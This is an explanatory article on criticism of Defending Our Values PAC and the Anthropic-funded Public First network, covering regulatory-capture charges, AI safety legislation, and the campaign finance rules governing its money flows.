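# Criticism of Defending Our Values PAC and Anthropic-linked political spending

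## What Defending Our Values PAC is and why it is criticised

Defending Our Values PAC is an American political committee that spends to elect Republicans who favour regulating artificial intelligence. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs it. By the end of September 2026 it had raised about $8.4 million, according to Transformer's election tracker page *Defending Our Values PAC*, and nearly all of that came from one nonprofit, Public First Action. Stewart founded the nonprofit in 2025 with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The nonprofit's largest known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and has given it $40 million. Much of the criticism starts from the fact that many of the rules the PAC's candidates support would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

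### How the money may flow

American law limits what a donor may give to a candidate for federal office, but not what the donor may spend independently to support that candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, sets out two conditions for an independent expenditure in *Making independent expenditures*: the message must openly call for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, and the spender must not have worked on it with the candidate or a party. Explicit words such as "Smith for Congress" meet the first condition, as does any message that a reasonable person could read only as a call to elect or defeat a candidate. An advertisement that praises a senator's bill and asks viewers to say thank you can fall outside the definition, even if it helps the senator.

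A super PAC is a committee that makes only independent expenditures. It may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs to two 2010 cases, *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and *SpeechNow*, a related case that followed. Companies may therefore give to super PACs as freely as people may, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists exceptions: foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors may not contribute.

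Super PACs must report their donors, but "social welfare" nonprofits, called 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, don't have to name theirs publicly. The IRS does not count campaigning for a candidate as social welfare, but it lets these groups do some political work as long as that is not their primary activity.

When a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and public records usually don't show who funded the nonprofit. Americans call political spending with undisclosed original donors dark money. The advertisement must name the committee that paid for it, but the name "Defending Our Values PAC" doesn't indicate any funding from a nonprofit or an AI company.

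### Leading the Future

The PAC exists because of a rival super PAC network, Leading the Future, which a group of technology investors and executives launched in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) covered the network for Fortune in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead…*. The launch release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), put the initial commitments at more than $100 million. The supporters it listed included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

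OpenAI was not on that list. News reports often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. That is a fair description of where the people work, but the Brockmans gave their own money, while Anthropic gave as a company.

Two political consultants, the Republican Zac Moffatt and the Democrat Josh Vlasto, lead the network. Their release promised to support candidates who share a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose those who do not, in primaries as well as general elections. That agenda is mostly about whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. Several states have passed their own AI laws, and Leading the Future wants to replace what it considers a patchwork with a single national framework through preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have lobbied against state safety rules, arguing that they could hamper innovation and weaken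 the United States in its technology race with China, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

The network has a separate arm for each party, American Mission PAC for Republicans and Think Big PAC for Democrats. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described as an offshoot for issue advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, had each given $12.5 million by the January 2026 filings. A few months later, the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

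The blogger danieleth, who favours regulation, explained in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* how such spending can change AI policy even though few people vote on AI. The super PAC uses a method that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. It buys advertisements for candidates who agree with it on AI and against candidates who don't. The advertisements don't mention AI, and instead cover healthcare, inflation or whatever else matters most to voters in the district. Politicians learn that opposing the industry hurts their campaigns and siding with it helps them, so the method can work without changing voters' minds about AI.

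The same post argued that a rival fund could break this mechanism without matching it dollar for dollar. The first money in a primary buys name recognition, and later money buys less. Polls also show that most Americans want more AI regulation, so a politician who can find campaign support on either side has good reason to side with the voters. I would call this the best case for the Public First network, except that it leaves open where the rival fund's money should come from. Before Anthropic had announced any gift, the post suggested early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic's corporate account.

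### The Public First network

Carson and Stewart announced their answer in late November 2025. It began with a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party. Their press release, quoted in Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, said the super PACs would back candidates "against those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". A third super PAC, open to both parties, followed. Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), its FEC registration form, is dated 25 November 2025 and lists the other two super PACs as affiliates.

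The names invite confusion. "Public First" can mean the nonprofit, the cross-party super PAC or the whole network, and journalists have used it for all three. The two networks line up like this:

| | Public First network | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Republican super PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission PAC |
| Democratic super PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big PAC |
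| Cross-party super PAC | Public First | Leading the Future |
| Leaders | Brad Carson, Chris Stewart | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto |

Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a project that tracks political money, calls Public First Action the parent organisation of its network and names Stewart as leader of the Republican super PAC and Carson as leader of the Democratic one. The nonprofit funds the super PACs, and money also moves between them. Axios found in the filings that the cross-party super PAC gave $300,000 to Defending Our Values and $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy in the first quarter of 2026.

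The nonprofit is much larger than the PAC that critics usually name. Its organisers said in June that they had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic said in *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026) that neither of its two donations may be used to influence an election.

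As for what the network wants, the clearest list comes from its main known donor. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action*, gave four priorities:

- transparency rules that let the public see how the leading AI developers manage risk
- a strong federal framework, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals
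- targeted regulation of the nearest serious dangers, which Anthropic identified as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Public First Action also sends a questionnaire to candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). It covers subjects including child protection, effects on the workforce and whistleblower protection.

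Both networks say they want a national framework, and Moffatt and Vlasto describe theirs as one that protects the safety of users and families. The networks disagree about what Congress must enact before it preempts state AI laws. Public First Action's first advertisement promoted a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would write a national framework into law, and Blackburn had also opposed an attempt in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) noted. If federal law displaced state laws and put little in their place, AI developers would face fewer rules than they do now. If Congress does nothing, they face a growing number of different state laws. The networks differ on which of these outcomes it is more important to prevent.

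### The appeal to conservatives

Regulation is hard to sell to Republican voters, and Defending Our Values presents it as a check on Silicon Valley. According to Fox News' *Two House races take center stage…* (2026), the PAC argues that conservatives should play a leading role in AI policy instead of leaving it to technology executives. A person familiar with the PAC's plans also told the outlet that it picked two House races partly because they could help Republicans keep their majority. This appeal suits chip controls, which a Republican can present as a way to keep American technology out of China's hands, and opposition to preemption, which can draw on the party's long attachment to states' rights.

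The largest effort of this kind is a $15 million conservative AI project, announced in July 2026. It opened with more than $7 million of advertising supporting Republican Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Republican Representative Byron Donalds. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the project would also pay for polling of conservative attitudes to AI. Further advertisements would support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors and other sensitive technology, along with members who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defence bill. Stewart said that AI executives had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation", but that "Republicans know better".

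"Support" has a broad meaning here. Hawley's seat was not up for election in 2026. Donalds was running for governor of Florida, and Leading the Future had already committed $5 million to his campaign, so for a time both networks were running ads for him.

Reports also differ on whose project it was. Axios and the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* attributed it to the nonprofit Public First Action, while Fox News attributed it to Defending Our Values PAC. The PAC's accounts support the first version. It held less than $315,000 at the end of June and had spent only $7.8 million in total by the end of September. It could have carried out part of a $15 million project, but most of the money must have come from the nonprofit. The difference matters because the PAC, unlike the nonprofit, has to publish its donors.

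Deseret News (2026) reported that the PAC had spent nearly $880,000 in June on advertisements for Representative Celeste Maloy in a Utah primary, so Fox News was incorrect when it also described the two House races as the PAC's first campaign investments.

### The charges

Critics most often say that Anthropic is paying for rules that would help its own business. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has accused the company of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to one's own benefit, for example by burdening rivals. Critics also object that Public First Action asks voters to trust its campaign for transparency while leaving most of its own donors unnamed. The broadest objection, which applies just as much to Leading the Future, is that AI companies and the people who run them should not pay to choose the lawmakers who will regulate them.

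## The charge of regulatory capture and the replies to it

The accusation that Anthropic wants regulation for commercial reasons predates the PAC. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, published an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In it he said he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). He also compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and, according to 404 Media, urged AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns.

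David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

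Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's public warnings and to the laws it supported. He can't have been talking about the PAC, which registered six weeks later, and Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action only in February 2026. Other critics later added the election money to the charge. In the spring of 2026, MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site, mentioned the first $20 million gift alongside Anthropic's support for state laws.

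### How Sacks's argument changed

A recent example of the "frenzy" was SB 53, which California's governor had signed two weeks before the post. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

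Even so, "principally responsible" overstates one company's role. Many other organisations had opposed the ten-year ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The state laws that followed were also fairly mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed and that those that passed mostly matched existing industry practice.

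Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. He had been a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of service, according to The Daily Signal. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Reuters reported. On 27 March he made his charge more specific on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. He said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under this regime, companies would need the government's permission to release a new model, or to sell GPUs, the chips that run AI, anywhere in the world.

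In the same remarks he allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological and not a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America's paraphrase. He said that it was a form of regulatory capture "regardless", because it would help big companies and create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". His October argument was different, because a "strategy based on fear-mongering" implies intent, while a company that sincerely feared AI could create moats without intending to.

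The dispute resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said so. Kahn described the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). The DMV, the state office that issues driving licences in the United States, is known for long queues. Sacks argued that a similar agency would leave AI models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China would not adopt the same constraints.

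### What the critics have at stake

Sacks made his career as an investor, and his firm, Craft Ventures, has backed Airbnb, Reddit and the defence startup Anduril, according to Fortune (2025). None of these competes with Anthropic in building large AI models, but people who invest in technology startups generally do better when regulation is light. Gizmodo mocked him for worrying about regulatory capture while he was a venture capitalist working in government.

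Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have a more direct interest. Their firm invests in AI startups, and both men are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. In November 2025 they hosted Sacks on the firm's podcast. The episode summary, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), promised to expose a "regulatory capture playbook" that "certain AI companies" were pushing. In March the White House named Andreessen to the council that Sacks co-chairs, along with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell more chips if Washington loosened its export controls.

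In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, called the idea that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists", people who want AI developed fast and with few restrictions. But some of Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture firm that has invested in it, as Fortune (2025) noted.

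The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants tighter rules on political money, is a critic with no AI investments to protect. Its paper *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) places Anthropic, along with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz, in a small group of companies, executives and investors who expect to profit from AI and so have a clear interest in how governments regulate it. This claim is weaker than Sacks's and much harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic having exaggerated any danger.

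### The replies

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Amodei's answer a week later was more useful because it contained claims that outsiders could check. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption to protect startups. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

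He went further in the August exchange, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians tended to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere tended to see it as a check on corporate power. He said both views were too simple and that whether a regulation was one or the other depended on what it contained.

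Chris Stewart and Brad Carson's nonprofit faces a related charge, that it is a front for Anthropic. In June its organisers announced that they had raised $20 million in ten days, and they attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that attack candidates who favour regulation, Axios reported. If they are right, many people besides Anthropic support the network. But this is hard to check because most of its donors are unnamed.

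### Testing the charge against the rules

Amodei's point about content suggests a way to test Sacks's charge without guessing at anyone's motives. A rule should count as capture in Sacks's sense only if the company sought it, it burdens the company's rivals more than the company itself, and the public gets too little from it to justify that burden.

The last condition matters because almost any safety rule is easier for a large company to follow. Kahn used restaurants as an example. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

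Anthropic sought California's SB 53. The law's main duty, to write and publish a safety framework, falls on a "large frontier developer", according to the bill's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces. The digest also uses the wider term "frontier developer". Amodei's account of the exemption is therefore right about the main duty, but it would be too broad if read to mean that a smaller company building the most advanced models has no duties.

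Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the law's $500 million threshold. The law's heaviest duty therefore fell on Anthropic and its largest competitors, not on the startups that Sacks said the law was damaging.

Larger companies still have some advantage. If compliance cost every covered company $5 million a year, a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold would pay 1% of its revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, would pay less than 0.01%. But a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety framework, and this duty seems unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. A bipartisan congressional discussion draft used the same $500 million figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

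Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, made the opposite complaint about SB 53. It argued that Anthropic supports the safety bills it likes, because the company opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the earlier bill because its precise testing requirements could quickly have become outdated. Whichever account is fairer, this history fits badly with Sacks's, since a company that wanted heavy rules to crush its competitors should have welcomed the stricter bill.

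**Chip export controls** fit the charge better. Anthropic has called for strict controls, and in July 2026 Amodei asked for tighter limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that reach authoritarian governments. The controls make it harder for Chinese AI companies to get computing power, while Anthropic can still buy chips, so they burden some of its rivals far more than they burden Anthropic. But they do little against OpenAI or American startups, the competitors Sacks usually says he wants to protect.

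Whether these controls amount to capture depends almost entirely on whether they benefit the public. Supporters believe the controls keep the best AI from China's military and intelligence services. Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley held that view in 2025, before the Public First network existed. Sacks considers it "excessively heavy-handed" to require permission for chip sales worldwide. This is a disagreement about national security, and Anthropic's motives don't affect who is right.

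Critics also accused Amodei of wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He denied it but acknowledged that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", according to Quartz (2026).

In June 2026 Anthropic published a much more ambitious proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). Its rules would apply only to companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

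These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

The framework also sets out ways for a government agency to block dangerous models. The agency could act if a company skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic offered these powers as options for policymakers, along with possible limits, such as making the agency go to court or stopping it from acting on its own view of the risk.

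Sacks's phrase "permissioning regime" partly fits the framework. The framework envisions a government that can stop a release, and The Decoder reported that Amodei's accompanying essay takes aviation as its model, with technical inspections before a product ships. But most of the framework's blocking powers apply only when a company has broken a rule or failed an assessment. A company that had done neither would not necessarily have to wait for approval.

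The thresholds would again spare most startups. Sacks's worry about moats is most plausible for the companies that the rules could still burden. A new company trying to catch up with the leaders could easily spend $1 billion a year on research before it earned much, so the thresholds would not spare it. Open-weight developers could also find it harder to comply. Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls, so it can restrict a model after release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The agency would also review the thresholds every year, and Anthropic suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. Such a threshold could cover companies that train powerful models cheaply.

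The rule would benefit the public greatly if AI could cause the disasters Anthropic describes and evaluators could spot the danger in time. Anthropic conceded that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Readers who think such disasters are unlikely will see a costly rule with little benefit, and will find the capture charge much more persuasive than readers who are afraid of AI will.

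AI companies commonly propose rules for themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its governance proposal eight days before Anthropic did, and that OpenAI specified preemption more fully than the measurements and thresholds that the rest of its plan depended on.

A power to block models is risky for a company to ask for if it only wants to hurt its competitors, because the government can use that power against the company too. On 12 June the Trump administration used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which called the decision a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported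 that Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unexpectedly, the angriest critics were people who wanted more regulation.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have preempted some state laws, including those on public disclosure and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

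Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft had better provisions on company security, but it let evaluators certify themselves, though in June Anthropic had suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators and had warned that companies might shop around for lenient ones. The draft also required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to be taking priority over its safety concerns.

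Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz quoted his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and found it inadequate, arguing that a company's opening offer shows lawmakers what it is willing to accept. Cimino also promised to revise the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough". On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

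The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted Washington to approve every model would be unlikely to write a bill that made models so hard to block. The draft is better evidence for regulatory capture in the broad sense, which doesn't require harm to rivals. The bill would have protected OpenAI and Google from the government too, so Anthropic would have gained no advantage over them. If the critics read the draft correctly, it would have harmed the public.

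### Belief and profit

Anthropic can easily be both sincere and self-interested, though people often argue as if it had to be one or the other. A company that believes AI is dangerous will hire safety researchers and build tests early. If the law later requires everyone to do the same, that company profits because it has already paid much of the cost and its competitors haven't, even though its belief came first. Self-interest can also affect the details, since someone who honestly wants AI regulation still has to choose among dozens of possible rules and may find the ones that suit their employer more convincing.

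Public statements can't settle the question of motive. Amodei told KQED he liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." A company could say that whether it was honest or calculating. Similarly, Sacks may truly fear for startups, but he would have reason to say so even if he didn't.

Cases where safety and profit conflict are more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by restricting sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, which a company that cared only about money would be unlikely to do. The leaked bill suggests self-interest, because it would have protected Anthropic from the kind of government action that the company had told Congress for months might be necessary.

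## What the money records show about Anthropic's role

No public filing shows Anthropic itself giving money to Defending Our Values PAC or to either of the other super PACs in the Public First network. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit, Public First Action, and says none of it may be spent on election work. Critics doubt that this makes much difference, because the nonprofit funds the super PACs and doesn't name its donors.

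### Who funds the PAC

Defending Our Values had raised $8.41 million by 30 September 2026, including $7.94 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer. Another $300,000 came from the cross-party super PAC, Public First. Individuals gave about $160,000, including $100,000 from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Todor Markov of Meta gave $50,000, and Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher, gave $5,000.

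Donors whom the public can't identify therefore supplied at least 94% of the PAC's money. The $300,000 that Public First sent in the first quarter of 2026 raises this share slightly, because about two-thirds of Public First's own money had come from the nonprofit at that point. Counting the whole transfer as hidden would bring the share to 98%. Anthropic employees gave the PAC $105,000 in their own names, just over 1% of its money.

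Anthropic's staff gave far more to the Public First super PAC. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million in May. In June Lofgren gave $999,900, and his colleagues Shauna Kravec, Leike and Nicholas Joseph gave $1.15 million between them. The staff total for Public First comes from Citation Needed, and the other totals below come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and its page on Jobs and Democracy PAC.

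| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September 2026 | From Public First Action | From Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.94 million (94%) | $0.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.40 million (74%) | at least $0.1 million |
| Public First | $4.91 million | $1.00 million (20%) | $3.15 million |

None of Amodei's $1 million had reached Defending Our Values by the end of September, because Public First's only transfer to the Republican super PAC, the $300,000, came before his gift. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Jobs and Democracy, on the Democratic side, received $4 million of the $4.4 million that Public First had paid out.

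People often mistake these staff gifts for donations by Anthropic, probably because FEC data list each donor's employer and people who track the money often group gifts by company. Citation Needed says that Anthropic is the main funder of the Public First super PAC, but its main funders are Anthropic employees, who gave their own money. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that also gives money to super PACs, so it is also wrong to say that Anthropic gave that sum to a super PAC.

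### The restriction on Anthropic's gifts

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million on 12 February 2026, it said the nonprofit would "support public education about AI" and promote safeguards. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. Anthropic didn't mention any restriction on the money.

Journalists naturally concluded that the money was for candidates, and the headline on Birnbaum's report that day said so. A week later Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic" had spent $450,000 for Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate in Manhattan. For two months neither Anthropic nor Public First Action publicly corrected this impression.

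In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". In *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, which broke the news, Transformer admitted that it, like everyone else, had assumed the money could be used that way. It argued that the confusion had probably helped the network without requiring it to spend the money, because politicians who believed Anthropic's wealth was backing Public First would worry less about defying Leading the Future.

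When Anthropic gave the second $20 million in July, it said publicly that the restriction applied to both gifts and covered state and local races as well as federal ones. The April statement had mentioned only federal elections, so either the spokesperson had described the first gift's terms too narrowly or Anthropic had since widened them. Anthropic's own statements are the only public evidence of those terms.

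By October some reporters, including Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, had described Anthropic's role correctly. But in its September paper, the Campaign Legal Center had listed Anthropic among donors who had given more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates". That description fits Leading the Future's donors, but it fits Anthropic only if the restriction makes no practical difference.

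### The federal contractor ban

Anthropic had a legal reason to restrict its gifts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and federal contractors may not contribute to federal election committees. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, the ban also covers gifts "to any person for any political purpose or use", so a company can break it by giving to a nonprofit. The ban applies to both direct and indirect contributions, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015 (FEC, 2015).

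The ban does not apply to a contractor's employees, officers or shareholders who give their own money, so Amodei's $1 million was allowed even if Anthropic could not have given the same sum. A contractor may also set up a traditional PAC, and Anthropic set up AnthroPAC in April. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The ban does not cover state and local elections, so the restriction Anthropic announced in July goes further than the ban requires.

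Soon after Brad Carson and Chris Stewart launched the network, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described how Anthropic might get around the ban by giving anonymously to the nonprofit, which could then pass the money to the super PACs. Carson and a spokesperson would not commit to refusing Anthropic's money.

Anthropic later funded the nonprofit, but it announced both gifts and says it barred their use in elections. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, told the newspaper that a contractor would break the law if it earmarked its gift for the super PACs. The restriction Anthropic describes would do the opposite. If that restriction exists and the nonprofit has followed it, the scheme the Examiner described did not happen.

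The risk of punishment would have been small in any case. Holman said none of his many complaints about indirect contributions by contractors had led to enforcement. Fines for direct contributions can also be small. The FEC fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC. However, the Campaign Legal Center said in *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts* that the FEC has generally enforced the ban on direct contributions, though it doesn't actively search campaign reports for violations.

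**The Pentagon dispute** complicates Anthropic's status. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Decrypt's *AI Giant Anthropic Files to Launch 'AnthroPAC' Amid Clash With Trump Administration* reports that Anthropic called this retaliation for its refusal to loosen limits on military uses of its AI, and that a judge temporarily blocked the designation. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

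A designation does not by itself end the contractor ban. Under the FEC's rule, the ban lasts until the company finishes the work or negotiations end, whichever is later, and it applies to contracts with any federal agency. The ban therefore still applied to Anthropic in July 2026 if the company had any federal contract or negotiation open. It is unclear from reporting on the dispute whether it did.

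### Whether the restriction matters

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, a person familiar with the matter told Axios, so other donors had given more than $60 million. By the end of September the nonprofit had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, an amount that the other donors' money could have covered more than twice.

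This makes it easy to believe that the nonprofit obeyed the restriction, because it had no need to break it. It also makes the restriction a weak limit on the network's election spending, because money is interchangeable. Suppose the nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $45 million on public education and $15 million on elections. If Anthropic then gives $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can move $20 million of the other donors' money from education to elections. It would then have $35 million for elections, more than double its original budget, without breaking the restriction.

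The example assumes the nonprofit had planned to spend $45 million on education anyway. If Anthropic's money paid for education that nobody would otherwise have funded, it freed no other money for elections.

A restricted gift can also raise the amount of election work that tax law allows. Transformer reported that people usually read the "primary activity" rule for 501(c)(4)s as limiting such work to less than half of a group's spending. If Public First Action spent $60 million, it could put just under $30 million into elections. If it spent another $40 million from Anthropic on education, the limit would rise to just under $50 million. Each restricted dollar would let the group spend up to 50 cents more of other donors' money on elections.

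It is unclear whether the network needed the extra room, because the limit depends on what the nonprofit spends, not on what it raises, and its total spending isn't public. The $24.3 million is below even the lower limit if the nonprofit spent all of the $60 million, but it may not have. To stay within the limit, it had to spend more than $24.3 million on other work, and Anthropic's $40 million could have paid for all of that. Transformer also noted that the nonprofit might have to keep its election work well below half of its spending.

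Before Anthropic's announcement on 12 February, Public First Action had sent its super PACs only $50,000, judging by the transfers that Citation Needed lists. It sent them $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February. We would expect this increase if Anthropic's gift had freed other money, but the 3 March primaries in Texas and North Carolina could also explain it. A network that wanted to influence those primaries had to pay for advertisements in February whether or not Anthropic gave anything.

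The restriction may also allow advertisements about candidates. Public First Action ran one saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. Transformer pointed out that such an advertisement does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic hasn't said whether its terms would allow one.

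Knowing who the other donors are, whether they also restricted their gifts, and how much the nonprofit has spent in total would settle most of this. In April, Transformer asked Public First Action what share of its contributions could go to elections, and whether the nearly $50 million that Carson had told the New York Times about belonged to the nonprofit or the super PACs. A spokesperson answered neither question. The same uncertainty applies to the $80 million, but the super PACs had raised only about $5 million directly from named donors, so resolving it would change the calculation only slightly.

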